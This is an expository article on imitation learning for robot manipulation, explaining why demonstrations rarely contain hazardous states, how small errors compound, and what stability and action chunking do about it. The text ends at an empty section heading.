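# Why robots trained on safe demonstrations lack experience of hazardous states

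## What robot demonstrations record and what they leave out

A robot policy is a rule that maps what a robot observes, usually camera images and the positions of its own joints, to its next action or actions. For arms that grasp and move objects, engineers often obtain the policy by imitation. A person operates the robot through a task many times, and a learning algorithm fits the policy to the recordings. The engineers then don't have to program the motion by hand or design a numerical reward for good motion.

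People who demonstrate a task to a robot do it carefully, so recordings of their demonstrations contain few hazardous states. These are situations in which harm is occurring or close, such as a near-collision, a load slipping out of the gripper, or a person within reach of a moving arm. A robot trained on the recordings can end up in any of these situations at work, with few or no examples to follow.

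### From an operator's hands to a policy

Most demonstrations come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely while a computer records the session. *DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical set-up. Thirteen institutions recorded the dataset of the same name on 18 robot arms of the same model. The operator holds virtual-reality controllers, and the gripper follows the operator's hand. Three stereo cameras film the scene, two from beside the table and one from the robot's wrist, and the system records actions 15 times a second. A program picks a random task from a list the operator entered for that scene. The operator attempts the task, marks whether it succeeded, and goes on to the next, making up to 100 attempts before moving the robot elsewhere. The 76,000 successful episodes total 350 hours, so an average episode lasts about 17 seconds and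 contains roughly 250 steps.

Suppose the task is to pick up a mug and put it on a tray, with a wine glass standing between the two. The operator lowers the gripper over the mug, closes it, lifts the mug, moves it well clear of the glass and sets it down. The recording has 250 steps, each pairing the sensor readings with the operator's command at that moment. Fifty repetitions yield about 12,500 pairs.

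Behaviour cloning is supervised learning on these pairs. The model receives the observation as input and has to predict the operator's action, much as an image classifier has to predict a label. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of learning robots, write the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, as

$$\mathcal{L}_{BC}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(h,g,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid h, g)\right]$$

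Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations, $h$ the observations so far, $g$ the task, and $a$ the operator's action (or a short sequence of actions). A policy with parameters $\theta$ assigns probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid h, g)$ to that action. Training adjusts $\theta$ to maximize the probability of the demonstrated actions.

Some policies output a single motion instead of a probability. Their loss is usually the squared distance between the predicted motion and the operator's. *Ratatouille* (2025), a paper on robots that navigate among people, gives this form for continuous actions. If the operator moved the gripper 10 millimetres forward and 5 down, and the policy predicts 8 forward and 5 down, the loss at that step is 4 square millimetres. Training lowers the average loss over all 12,500 pairs.

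Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and an instruction such as "put the mug on the tray" and output robot actions. A VLA starts from a vision-language model already trained on large collections of images and text. That training gives it a broad ability to recognise things but does not teach it the motions. Gao and colleagues describe recognising an object and selecting a feasible action as distinct requirements. A VLA may well identify a human hand in the image but have no demonstration of what to do when a hand is in the way.

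Whatever the model, the loss is computed only on states in $\mathcal{D}$. When the robot runs by itself, its states depend on the policy's own earlier actions and on whatever happens in the room. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines covariate shift as a mismatch between the distribution of data during training and the distribution at deployment. (A covariate is a statistical term for an input.) Unlike an image classifier, whose mistake on one photograph doesn't change the next photograph, a robot that closes its gripper a centimetre too far to the left changes its next observation, and perhaps all the later ones. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) lists the ordinary causes of the first deviation: a model with too little capacity to reproduce the expert, a finite set of demonstrations, and imperfect demonstrations.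 Every real project has at least one of these, so a cloned policy normally faces some covariate shift.

### Why the hazards are missing

The first reason demonstrations lack hazardous states is that operators are competent. An operator who sees a mug approaching a glass steers away long before contact, so the near-collision never happens. Projects encourage this. *RoboMIND* (2024), which presents a dataset of about 107,000 teleoperated trajectories, describes rotating operators so that they can rest and stay focused, and its quality criteria include avoiding unnecessary contacts and repeated grabbing. Both rules make the data cleaner, but they also remove the moments when something nearly went wrong and the operator corrected it.

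Operators sometimes fail, but a second filter removes many of the failures they record. About 16,000 DROID attempts, roughly one in six, are labelled "not successful". Khazatsky and colleagues released these but did not count them towards the size of the dataset, and later users can easily drop them. The training subset in *MolmoAct2* (2026), a paper on a robot model for real-world use, keeps 74,604 DROID episodes, all marked successful. RoboMIND's inspectors check the videos frame by frame and remove failures, such as a carrot that fell when the gripper opened. The project publishes some 5,000 failures separately, with their causes.

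*Visible Touch* (2026), which trained policies with touch sensing, tried reviewing its demonstrations offline and found that this biased the data toward "shorter, less recoverable trajectories". It dropped success as a criterion and kept 397 of 400 episodes. The project was small, with four tasks, but it is direct evidence that a success filter also removes useful recordings, including some long episodes in which an operator got into difficulty and recovered.

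People, by contrast, are missing because operators are supposed to stay out of the camera's view. The DROID protocol lists "teleoperator in camera view" among the common mistakes it tries to prevent. This is presumably a sound rule, since a policy could otherwise learn to use the operator's arm as a cue that will be absent later. But it also means that the person most likely to be near the robot arm seldom appears in the data.

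Finally, some datasets exclude collisions by design. In *LIBERO-Safety*, for example, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a collision-avoiding motion planner to generate 19,664 simulated demonstrations, which people then screened.

Broader descriptions in the literature agree with these examples. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot data, finds that most datasets are strongly biased toward success, with failed and near-failed trajectories often discarded or only coarsely labelled. *FailSafe* (2025) describes the large VLA datasets, simulated or teleoperated, as typically made up of clean trajectories. In *FLARE*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) call the usual demonstrations "failure-free" and blame them for VLAs' inability to recover from a missed grasp, a dropped object or an unexpected collision. The last two papers propose remedies for the gap they describe,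 which creates some incentive to exaggerate it. The collection protocols are better evidence because they were written only to get good data.

### A count on one dataset

"Failure-free" is too strong for DROID. *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which trains policies on human interventions, examined a 1% sample of the dataset for recoveries and corrections. It defines a recovery as bringing the robot back to a state like those earlier in the demonstrations, and a correction as moving it on to a state from a later part of the task. For example, if the gripper comes down crooked on the mug, an operator can recover by backing off to a point above the mug, or correct by twisting the gripper into place and carrying on.

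They found at least one recovery in 3.68% of the episodes and at least one correction in 16.58%. A 1% sample of the 76,000 successful episodes is 760 episodes, so these shares correspond to 28 episodes with a recovery and 126 with a correction. If the sample also covered unsuccessful attempts, it held about 920 episodes, and the counts are about 34 and 153. At the same rates, the 76,000 successes would include about 2,800 episodes with a recovery and 12,600 with a correction. The recovery estimate is imprecise because it is based on only 28 cases. Assuming a random sample, anything from about 1,900 to 4,000 would be compatible with the result.

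So operators adjust their course fairly often and rarely retreat. The audit gives little indication of how often they were near harm. Hu and colleagues do not report the number of collisions, dropped objects or people in the scene, or describe how they labelled the episodes. Recoveries are also a poor proxy for hazards, because backing off from a crooked grasp on a sponge endangers nothing, and a mug that falls and breaks cannot be recovered. The operator would probably mark the episode with the broken mug as unsuccessful. The 3.68% measures only how often DROID shows a robot retreating to familiar ground. The share of hazardous states could be far lower, and nobody has published it.

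### Three routes into a hazardous state

The examples so far mix hazards with different causes, and it helps to pull them apart.

In the first case, the policy drifts. It swings around the wine glass slightly more tightly than the operator did, the next few actions do not correct this, and the gripper passes within millimetres of the glass. The second case is a failed manipulation. The policy closes the gripper too high on the mug, which slips during the lift and is now falling or lying on its side. In the third case, the policy has made no error, but someone reaches across the table for the glass while the arm is moving.

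A standard formula shows where the difference lies. Gammelli and colleagues write the probability of a whole run $\tau$, with states $x_t$ and actions $u_t$ over $T$ decision steps, as

$$p_\theta(\tau) = p(x_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, u_t)\,\pi_\theta(u_t \mid x_t)$$

The factor $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, and training changes nothing else. The factor $p(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, u_t)$ is the world: how objects respond to being pushed or held, and also who walks into the room. Drift enters through the policy's factor. A dropped load usually starts there too, with a bad grip, although a wet handle can defeat a good one. The reaching hand belongs to the world's factor, and no value of $\theta$ makes it rarer. (There are exceptions, such as a person who steps in to pick up what the robot has dropped.)

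This determines which remedy can help. Making the policy a more accurate copy of the operator will reduce drift and bad grips, and the hazards that follow from them, but not how often a person reaches in. Even a policy that matched the operator perfectly on every recorded state would face that event as often as before, with no example of how to respond. Data that engineers gather by running the policy and watching where it goes wrong has a similar limit. These runs will contain near-collisions and dropped mugs, because the policy produces them, but they will contain a person only if one happens to come by. For the third route, then, somebody has to stage the event and record a good response, or a separate component has to detect the person and override the policy.

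### What the operator was avoiding

The recordings also leave out the reasons for the operators' movements, and this would be true even if the operators were clumsier. When an operator swings wide to avoid a glass, the data contain the swing but not the reason for it.

If two policies each deviate from the operator's path by 20 millimetres at the critical step, one toward the glass and one away from it, the squared error is 400 square millimetres for both. The probabilistic version of the loss has the same limitation. Raising the probability of the demonstrated action lowers the total left for all the others, but the data don't rank those others. A harmless detour and a sweep through the glass both count only as actions the operator did not take. *Failing Forward* (2026) makes this point about VLAs trained only on successful demonstrations: the policy "lacks explicit signals to avoid nearby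 failure-prone actions".

Varied demonstrations can indirectly convey some information about a hazard. If a glass stands in a different place in each demonstration and the robot's path bends around it, a policy that fits the data well has to depend on where the glass is. The demonstrations still don't show what to do once the gripper is touching the glass.

Curators have good reason to discard failed episodes, because the behaviour cloning loss treats every recorded action as one to copy. Leaving a dropped mug in the data trains the robot to drop mugs. Gao and colleagues note that failed episodes can still support methods that learn from rewards, and that their successful stretches can serve for imitation. But plain cloning benefits from a hazardous state only when the data pairs it with a good action. Someone has to bring the robot to the edge of the glass, or leave the mug on its side,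 and then demonstrate what to do next.

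## How small errors carry a policy into states nobody demonstrated

A policy's small errors can bring the robot to the edge of the wine glass without anyone putting it there, because each error changes the states that follow. How quickly this happens depends partly on the size of the errors, but more on whether the robot and its surroundings shrink or enlarge a deviation.

### The quadratic bound

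The best-known result covers policies that choose from a short list of actions, like the buttons on a game controller. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state it for a task of $T$ decision steps, the horizon. Each step costs between 0 and 1, and $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of a run under policy $\pi$. The expert's policy is $\pi^*$. The error rate $\epsilon$ is the share of steps at which the learned policy would pick a different action from the expert, measured on the states that the expert visits. (An engineer can estimate it from held-out demonstrations.) Then

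$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

Suppose the learned policy and the expert start from the same state, in worlds that respond identically to identical actions. Both runs stay in the same state until the policy picks a different action from the expert. The policy therefore makes its first mistake in a state that the expert also visits, and we can use the demonstrations to measure how often it errs there. If $\epsilon_t$ is the policy's error rate at step $t$ on the expert's states, then the first mistake falls on step $t$ with probability at most $\epsilon_t$.

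After that mistake there is no guarantee at all. The policy may be in a state without any demonstrations, and in the worst case it pays the full cost of 1 at step $t$ and at every later step, which makes $T-t+1$ steps. Adding up over all possible moments for the first mistake gives

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \le T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t = T \cdot T\epsilon$$

One factor of $T$ counts the opportunities for a first mistake. The other counts the steps that a first mistake can spoil.

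If a policy has an error rate of 0.001 and runs for 100 steps, the bound allows up to 10 expected mistakes per run. If errors did not compound, so that the policy still erred once in a thousand steps whatever state it was in, the expected number would be 0.1. Over 250 steps, the average length of a DROID episode, the bound allows up to 62.5 expected mistakes, compared with 0.25 if errors did not compound.

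Ross and colleagues point out that some problems reach the bound. In the worst case, all the error is in the first step, so the policy starts one run in ten wrongly and gets all 100 steps of that run wrong. If the error rate is the same at every step, the expected number of mistakes is at most about 5.

For hazards it matters which factor of $T$ one looks at. The chance that the policy ever departs from the expert's choices is at most $T\epsilon$, or 10% in this example. A collision only has to happen once, so with discrete actions its probability exceeds the expert's by at most that 10%. The second factor measures how long the policy stays lost, and how much harm this does depends on what is within reach. (The remedy that Ross and colleagues propose, DAgger, has the expert label states that the policy reaches by itself, which can reduce the growth from quadratic to linear.)

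### A mistake that feeds the next one

The derivation assumes the worst after the first mistake. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a driving example in which the worst case arises naturally. A car learns from a human driver to stop at a yellow light. The driver watches the light and the pedestrians, but at most moments also repeats the previous action.

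Suppose the driver changes pedals once every 100 steps. A policy that ignores the road and repeats the previous action will agree with the driver on 99% of the recorded steps, and a policy that receives the previous action as an input will tend to learn this shortcut. In the recordings, that action always came from a competent driver, but on the road it comes from the policy itself. If the policy brakes once by mistake, the previous action at the next step is "brake", so it brakes again and keeps braking.

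Removing the previous action from the inputs doesn't fully solve this. Spencer and colleagues distinguish a direct channel, in which the policy receives its last action as an input, from an indirect one, in which the last action has changed the physical state. An arm that has begun to swing toward the glass will look much like an arm partway through a demonstrated swing in the latest camera frames.

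Spencer and colleagues classify such loops as covariate shift, whereas earlier researchers had blamed them on a confusion of correlation with cause. In the cases Spencer and colleagues examined, the policy could observe every relevant variable, so enough data covering every state would have fixed the problem. They divide covariate shift into three regimes, according to whether the policy can match the expert exactly and whether the expert visits every state the policy will reach.

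### Why exact agreement is the wrong measure for motion

So far $\epsilon$ has counted any difference between the policy's action and the demonstrator's as a disagreement, however small. That works for a brake pedal that is either down or up, but a robot arm's motion has several continuous components. If the operator moved the arm 8 millimetres and the policy predicts 8.01, that still counts as a disagreement.

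Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, consider a learner that must reproduce a function on the interval from 0 to 1, with slope never above 1, from $n$ exact examples. Its prediction error can fall as $1/n$, but in the worst case its prediction almost never equals the true value exactly, so $\epsilon$ stays at 1 however many examples it has. With $\epsilon = 1$, the quadratic bound is useless because it allows 10,000 mistakes in a run of 100 steps.

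Some policies round each motion to one of a fixed set of values, which makes exact agreement possible again. But the rounding error remains, and Simchowitz and colleagues note that it can compound exponentially. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) derives a much milder result, a failure probability proportional to the horizon and the rounding error, under conditions that include a closed loop in which deviations shrink. In both analyses, the outcome depends on how a small deviation changes from one step to the next.

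### Half a millimetre per step

Suppose the gripper should pass the wine glass with 50 millimetres to spare, and the policy errs toward the glass by 0.5 millimetres at every step. Suppose also that any existing deviation grows by 5% per step. This could happen because the policy, slightly off the demonstrated path, responds with a motion that takes it further off. If $x(t)$ is the deviation in millimetres after $t$ steps, then

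$$x(t+1) = 1.05\,x(t) + 0.5, \qquad x(0) = 0$$

and the solution is $x(t) = 10\,(1.05^t - 1)$. The deviation is about 6 millimetres after 10 steps and 17 after 20, and the gripper touches the glass at step 37. At DROID's 15 steps per second that takes two and a half seconds.

| Factor on the deviation per step | Contact with an error of 0.5 mm per step | Contact with an error of 0.25 mm per step |
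|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | step 37 | step 50 |
| 1.00 | step 100 | step 200 |
| 0.90 | never (stays below 5 mm) | never (stays below 2.5 mm) |

When deviations grow, halving the error per step delays contact by only 13 steps, and each further halving adds about 14 more. If the error falls as one over the square root of the number of demonstrations, a common rate in statistics, each halving requires four times the data. To complete 250 steps without contact, the policy would need an error below 13 nanometres per step, which at that rate would require more than a billion times the original data.

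No real arm is likely to keep up 5% growth for 250 steps. But the table does show that the benefit of greater accuracy depends on the growth factor. The original policy was already safe with a factor of 0.9, while even a far more accurate one still hits the glass with a factor of 1.05.

### Incremental stability

Control theorists call the bottom row of the table stable. More precisely, a system is incrementally stable if two runs of it, differing in their starting states or in some of their actions, draw together again once the actions agree. Simchowitz and colleagues use an exponential version of this property. It requires constants $C \ge 1$ and $\rho$ between 0 and 1 such that, for any two runs with states $x, x'$ and actions $u, u'$,

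$$\|x_{t+1}-x'_{t+1}\| \le C\rho^{t}\,\|x_1-x'_1\| + \sum_{k=1}^{t} C\rho^{\,t-k}\,\|u_k-u'_k\|$$

The first term is the difference between the starting states, which shrinks by a factor of $\rho$ at each step. The sum contains one term for each difference in the actions, and each term shrinks from the moment the difference occurs. If the starting states are the same and the actions never differ by more than $\delta$, the right-hand side never exceeds $C\delta/(1-\rho)$, however long the run. With $C=1$, $\rho=0.9$ and $\delta=0.5$ millimetres, this bound is the 5 millimetres in the table.

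A system can be unstable in open loop or in closed loop. In open loop, the robot carries out a fixed sequence of actions without observing the results, while in closed loop a policy observes each new state and reacts to it. A slow bicycle is unstable in open loop, but a competent rider makes it stable in closed loop.

The demonstrator controls the system in a stable closed loop, but the deployed robot runs in closed loop with the *learned* policy. If that loop is also stable, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the robot's performance falls short of the demonstrator's by at most a fixed multiple of the policy's summed error on the demonstrator's states. The multiple does not depend on the length of the run.

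### The exponential lower bounds

It would be natural to expect an accurate copy of a stabilising expert to be stabilising as well, at least on a robot that is already stable by itself. The main theorem of Simchowitz and colleagues refutes this. They construct a family of problems in which the robot is stable in open loop, the expert keeps it stable in closed loop, and both are smooth and deterministic. Supervised learning can reduce the error on the expert's states to roughly some small $\epsilon_n$ that falls as the number of demonstrations $n$ grows. For at least one problem in the family, the expected extra cost in operation is nevertheless at least proportional to

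$$1.05^{T}\,\epsilon_n$$

up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the learned policy is. Over 100 steps the factor is about 130, and over 250 steps about 200,000.

The theorem applies to every learning method that returns a simple policy, meaning one that is smooth, reacts only to the current state, and adds the same randomness, if any, in every state. This is true however the method uses the demonstrations. Methods that infer the expert's goals or learn from recorded rewards have the same problem as behaviour cloning unless they can interact further with the robot or the expert.

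If the robot and its surroundings may be unstable in open loop, the factor becomes $2^{T}$, again up to a ceiling. No policy can avoid this, even if it has memory, makes sudden jumps or randomises. Expert demonstrations alone then don't contain enough information to prevent the exponential growth in error.

### Two systems with the same demonstrations

The proof rests on a pair of systems that the learner cannot tell apart. A one-dimensional version, which Simchowitz and colleagues use for illustration, shows the idea. Let the deviation $x$ follow

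$$x_{t+1} = \xi\rho\,x_t + u_t$$

where $\rho$ is, say, 1.05, and $\xi$ is either $+1$ or $-1$. The expert knows the sign and the learner doesn't. The expert also performs the opening step of the task perfectly, so the deviation is zero from then on and the expert has nothing to correct. The recordings look the same for both signs.

A slight error in the first step leaves the learner with a small deviation. Near zero, any smooth policy that does nothing at zero is approximately $u = kx$ for some $k$, so each step multiplies the deviation by $k + 1.05$ in one system and by $k - 1.05$ in the other. To shrink the deviation in both systems, both multipliers would have to lie between $-1$ and $1$, but they are 2.1 apart and that interval is only 2 wide. Whatever $k$ the learner chooses, the deviation grows exponentially in at least one of the systems, which may be the real one.

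For example, a driver who reverses a car and trailer in a perfectly straight line, with the wheel centred, doesn't show how to steer when the trailer swings out. The correct response is the opposite of what a driver without a trailer would do.

The one-dimensional system grows without bound even when no action is taken. For the stable case, Simchowitz and colleagues need a pair of systems with two coordinates each, both of which return to zero without any action. Doing nothing would then be safe, but in the relevant demonstrations, which run along the second coordinate, the expert's action cancels that coordinate's effect on the first. In one of the systems, that effect kept the first coordinate from growing. A learner that copies the demonstrated action faithfully also removes the effect, and it must still choose a response to the first coordinate, which the demonstrations never show. Any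 choice $a$ gives multipliers of $1+\mu+a$ in one system and $-(1-\tfrac{\mu}{4})+a$ in the other, where $\mu$ is a positive constant of at most one half, so the two multipliers are again more than 2 apart.

This worst-case argument proves that such problems exist, but picking up a mug may not be one of them. The argument also applies only when the dynamics are unknown, because if they were known, the learner could be restricted to policies that stabilise the robot. The same authors also prove that widely spread demonstrations avoid the difficulty.

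Still, their experiment on the stable construction gives reason to worry about judging a policy by its held-out error. As training went on, the validation loss of plain behaviour cloning fell, but the policy strayed further from the expert's path when it was run. Random actions ended up closer to that path than every learned policy, because the system was stable when left alone.

### How often deviations grow in manipulation tasks

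Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested whether ordinary tasks resemble these constructions, using twelve simulated tasks that included lifting an object, hanging up a tool and opening a kitchen drawer. At each tested state, Goyal nudged one action by an amount typical of a trained policy's errors, replayed the remaining actions unchanged, and measured the gap to the undisturbed run over the next 24 steps. A state counted as stable if the gap shrank at a rate that would at least halve it over that window, and as unstable if the gap grew at a rate that would at least double it.

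Only 0 to 5.5% of states were stable, depending on the task and where the states came from. Between 3% and 31% were unstable, and the rest showed no change clear and large enough to count as either. When only the first 8 steps were measured, 40% to 85% were unstable. Most gaps opened quickly and then levelled off. Giving the policy a new observation after the nudge often stopped the gap from clearly growing but rarely made it clearly shrink.

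The median gap grew by 1% to 3% per step over 24 steps, and by 5% to 12% per step over 8 steps on sequences that the policies themselves had planned. The 5% growth in the wine-glass example is therefore realistic for a short spell but too pessimistic for 37 steps in a row. But Goyal introduced only one error per test, while a policy adds a new one at every step, so the measurements don't show how those errors accumulate.

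### Action chunks and their price

Most robot policies now predict an action chunk, a short sequence of actions that the robot executes without taking new observations. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, know of almost no large-scale training effort since 2023 without action chunking. Stability theory offers a reason why observing less often helps.

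While executing a chunk of actions, the policy cannot react to its own deviation and so cannot amplify it. If the robot is stable in open loop, the deviation shrinks during the chunk, leaving the robot closer to the demonstrated states at the next observation. Suppose the policy's reaction can enlarge a deviation at most tenfold, and the robot's stability multiplies it by 0.7 at each step. After a seven-step chunk, the deviation is 8% of its original size, so even a tenfold enlargement leaves it smaller than it started. With a one-step chunk, it could grow to seven times its original size.

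Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, turn this into a theorem. They assume that the robot is incrementally stable in open loop, that the policy responds to small changes in state with proportionately small changes in action, and that it would be stable on the model of the dynamics from which it derives its chunks. This model may be wrong. If the chunks are longer than a threshold of the form

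$$\ell > \frac{\log\big(\mathrm{poly}(L_\pi, C)\big)}{\log(1/\rho)}$$

then the squared error over the whole run is at most a constant times the squared error on the demonstrations, and the constant doesn't depend on the horizon. Here $L_\pi$ measures how sharply the policy reacts, $C$ and $\rho$ are the stability constants, and "poly" stands for some polynomial. The robot really has to execute the chunk. Predicting many actions and then looking again after the first one gives no such protection.

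The theorem requires open-loop stability, and Zhang and colleagues argue that robot arms often get it from their low-level controllers. If the policy commands a position and a fast controller drives the gripper there, a command 5 millimetres off leaves the gripper only about 5 millimetres off. (*Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026) studies how the stiffness of such a controller changes how errors grow.) However, the controller stabilises only the arm, so a mug slipping out of the gripper keeps slipping and a leaning glass still falls. Goyal found that only a small share of states were clearly stable, which also suggests that the assumption is often doubtful once the arm interacts with objects.

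Executing actions in chunks can make the policy less likely to drift into the glass, but it can also make the robot slower to stop for a person reaching for the glass. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading systems execute chunks as long as 0.5 to 1 second. An arm moving at 0.5 metres per second covers 25 centimetres in a half-second chunk. If a hand enters its path just after the chunk begins, the arm will travel that whole distance before the policy responds. For a hand that appears at a random moment, the average is half that distance. The time needed to compute the next chunk adds to the delay.

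### Do chunks work by limiting compounding error?

If chunks help mainly because they limit compounding error, their success is indirect evidence that compounding error is a serious problem in practice. Two papers from August 2026 examine this inference and reach partly different conclusions.

Zeng and colleagues propose that chunks help a policy imitate actions that depend on the demonstrator's memory, which the policy can't access. A person who has lined up a part often pauses for a second before pushing it in. Most policies see only the last one or two camera frames, which look the same throughout the pause. These frames don't show how long the policy has already waited, so it may wait forever or repeat the alignment over and over. A chunk that spans the pause gets the policy past it.

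To test this, they trained policies on four simulated tasks, including assembling a table leg and meshing gears. Each policy received two frames, predicted 15 actions, and executed a chunk of 1 to 15 of them before observing again. Policies trained on human demonstrations did best with chunks of intermediate length. Policies trained on demonstrations from a script with no hidden memory had the highest success rate, or close to it, when they observed after every action. Adding pauses and repeated alignments to the script for the table-leg task restored the advantage of longer chunks.

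They then tried to reduce compounding error, on the table-leg task only. If compounding error were the main reason to use long chunks, reducing it should favour short ones. First, they trained policies on 100, 200, 400 and 1,000 scripted demonstrations. At 100, even policies trained on the memoryless script did best with chunks of four steps, a sign that compounding error mattered. From 200 upward, more data changed the best chunk length only slightly. Second, they took policies trained on 200 demonstrations and ran three rounds of corrections. In each round they ran the policy, chose a moment to intervene before each failure, and added 40 corrections starting from those moments to the training data. The best chunk length became slightly shorter for the memoryless script and did not change noticeably for the script with memory.

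With 200 or more demonstrations, hidden memory explained the benefit of chunks better than compounding error did. Giving the policy more frames also largely removed the need for long chunks. With 1,000 scripted demonstrations, the best policies with 12 to 20 frames succeeded in 93.2% of runs while executing fewer than four steps at a time, compared with 90.6% for the best two-frame policy, which used chunks of six. If this holds up elsewhere, robots could move reliably and still react quickly.

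Lazzati and colleagues agree that demonstrators have hidden memory but find that it explains only part of the benefit of chunks. Across 90 simulated tasks, the gain from chunks had little correlation with how much hidden memory the demonstrations showed. They also tested a delayed policy, which computes a new action at every step from an observation several steps old. Policies that used the current frame for each action succeeded in 68.9% of runs, chunked policies in 89.2% and delayed policies in 94.0%. They attribute this to older observations coming from a time when the robot had drifted less. They prove that in smooth systems, over $H$ steps, errors can grow as $2^{H}$ for a policy that uses only the current state, but at most as $(k+1)^{H/k}$ with chunks or delays of $k$ steps. For $H=100$ and $k=10$, the growth factor falls from about $10^{30}$ to $10^{10}$, which is still too large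 for the guarantee to be of practical use. Delay also doesn't help the person reaching across the table, because a delayed policy always acts on where the hand was $k$ steps ago.

The amount of data may explain some of the disagreement. The 90 tasks come with 50 demonstrations each. Zhang and colleagues found a large benefit from chunks on a tool-hanging task with 100 demonstrations, using demonstrations and observations that should have limited any role for hidden memory. Zeng and colleagues also saw a clear effect of compounding error at 100 demonstrations, but their threshold of 200 comes from one task, and a harder task may well have a higher one. In the gear task, they had also added a little noise to the script's motions, which itself reduces compounding error, because perfect insertions would have covered only a narrow range of states that the policy could easily leave.

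Their result is also about which chunk length works best. A policy can perform best with short chunks and still drift into trouble in some runs, and the correction rounds did fix basic errors such as missed insertions. Zeng and colleagues measured task success over 500 simulated runs per setting, but did not count collisions, dropped parts or near misses. One failure they illustrate comes from a simulated kitchen, where the robot approaches a light switch, suddenly turns toward a stove knob and collides. In the success rate, that run counts the same as one in which the robot hovers over a table leg until time runs out.

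## The case that more and more varied demonstrations are enough

A policy that stays on the demonstrated path doesn't need to know what to do elsewhere. The simplest remedy for its lack of experience with hazards is therefore to collect more demonstrations, so that it seldom leaves that path, and to vary them, so that when it does leave, it ends up somewhere a demonstrator has also been. Theorems support both parts of this argument, and several robotics companies have invested heavily in this approach.

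### A guarantee without the horizon

The quadratic bound multiplies the error rate per step by the square of the horizon $T$. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, start from whole runs. Let $q$ be the probability that the learned policy disagrees with the expert at least once during a run. The expert's run and the policy's run coincide up to the first disagreement, so $q is the same on both$. Demonstrations therefore give direct information about $q$, without a factor of $T$ for the difference between the states the expert and the policy visit. If the total reward of a run lies between 0 and $R$, the policy earns on average at most $Rq$ less than the expert.

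The remaining step is to make $q$ small. Minimising the log loss, which is the behaviour cloning loss given earlier, fits the probability of entire demonstrated runs. The error of that fit shrinks as $1/n$ with the number of demonstrations $n$, however long each one is. For a deterministic expert, it follows that with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$V(\pi^*) - V(\hat\pi) \le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

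where $V$ is the expected total reward, $\hat\pi$ the learned policy, and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies among which training chooses.

Suppose a run earns 1 if it ends without a collision and 0 otherwise. Then $R = 1$, and the left-hand side is the learned policy's collision probability minus the expert's. With a million candidate policies and $\delta$ at 1%, about 1,530 demonstrations bring this difference below 10 percentage points, and about 15,300 bring it below 1 percentage point. These numbers are the same for runs of 100 or 10,000 steps, and none of the demonstrations has to contain a near-collision. A real network can represent far more than a million policies, so these figures aren't suitable for planning a project, but the argument about run length doesn't depend on them.

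Foster and colleagues also prove that, for tasks in which the robot can earn a reward at every step, no method beats this rate on every such task, even if it can consult the expert while the robot runs. Anyone who thinks that demonstrations alone must fail on long tasks has to identify which condition of the theorem does not hold.

### Where the guarantee stops

The first condition is that the learner can represent the expert's policy. This fails for the demonstrator who pauses before pushing a part in, because a policy that sees only two camera frames cannot time the pause. If the best available policy picks a wrong action in a share $\epsilon$ of the expert's steps, the guarantee for cloning that minimises wrong actions worsens by about $RT\epsilon$. With $R = 1$, $T = 250$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, this could add up to roughly 25 percentage points to the collision probability, and no number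 of demonstrations removes it. Foster and colleagues can restore a guarantee that does not depend on the horizon, but only by assuming that the best available policy is close to the expert over whole runs.

In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) prove that when this condition fails, a method restricted to recorded demonstrations can need more of them as the expert's policy becomes more complex, even if the long-run value of each action is easy to represent. A learner that can query the expert during its own runs avoids this dependence on the policy's complexity.

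The theorem's guarantee also depends on the rewards and policies. If every step can add up to 1 to the loss, then $R = T$ and the bound on the loss grows linearly with the horizon. If only the first collision in a run counts, $R = 1$ is the natural choice. The set of policies must not become more complex as runs get longer, which is usually true when one network handles all steps. The $1/n$ rate also requires a deterministic expert. Human operators vary from one attempt to the next, and for them the error falls only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many.

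The theorem's set-up also assumes that the policy runs in the same environment where the expert gave the demonstrations, which is easy to overlook. If operators kept everyone away from the table during recording, but people walk past it when the robot is in use, the theorem no longer applies, however well the policy has learned.

Simchowitz and colleagues raise the most important objection for robot arms. When the expert is deterministic, the theorem's distance between policies counts any inexact match as a full disagreement. A learned policy's continuous actions almost never match the expert's exactly, so $q = 1$ and the bound permits the loss of the entire reward.

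Foster and colleagues did test a task with continuous actions, in which a simulated figure walks by controlling its joints. The gap to the expert did not grow with the horizon, although the guarantee doesn't strictly cover this case. However, they gave the learner the same network architecture as the expert. Spencer and colleagues had also earlier listed this task among benchmarks too easy to show compounding error; in their test, a policy cloned from 25 demonstrations scored 5,349 on average and the expert 5,496. The task also has no fragile objects. The result shows that the exponential growth in the lower bounds is not inevitable, but it gives little information about tasks that do have them.

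### Demonstrations spread around the path

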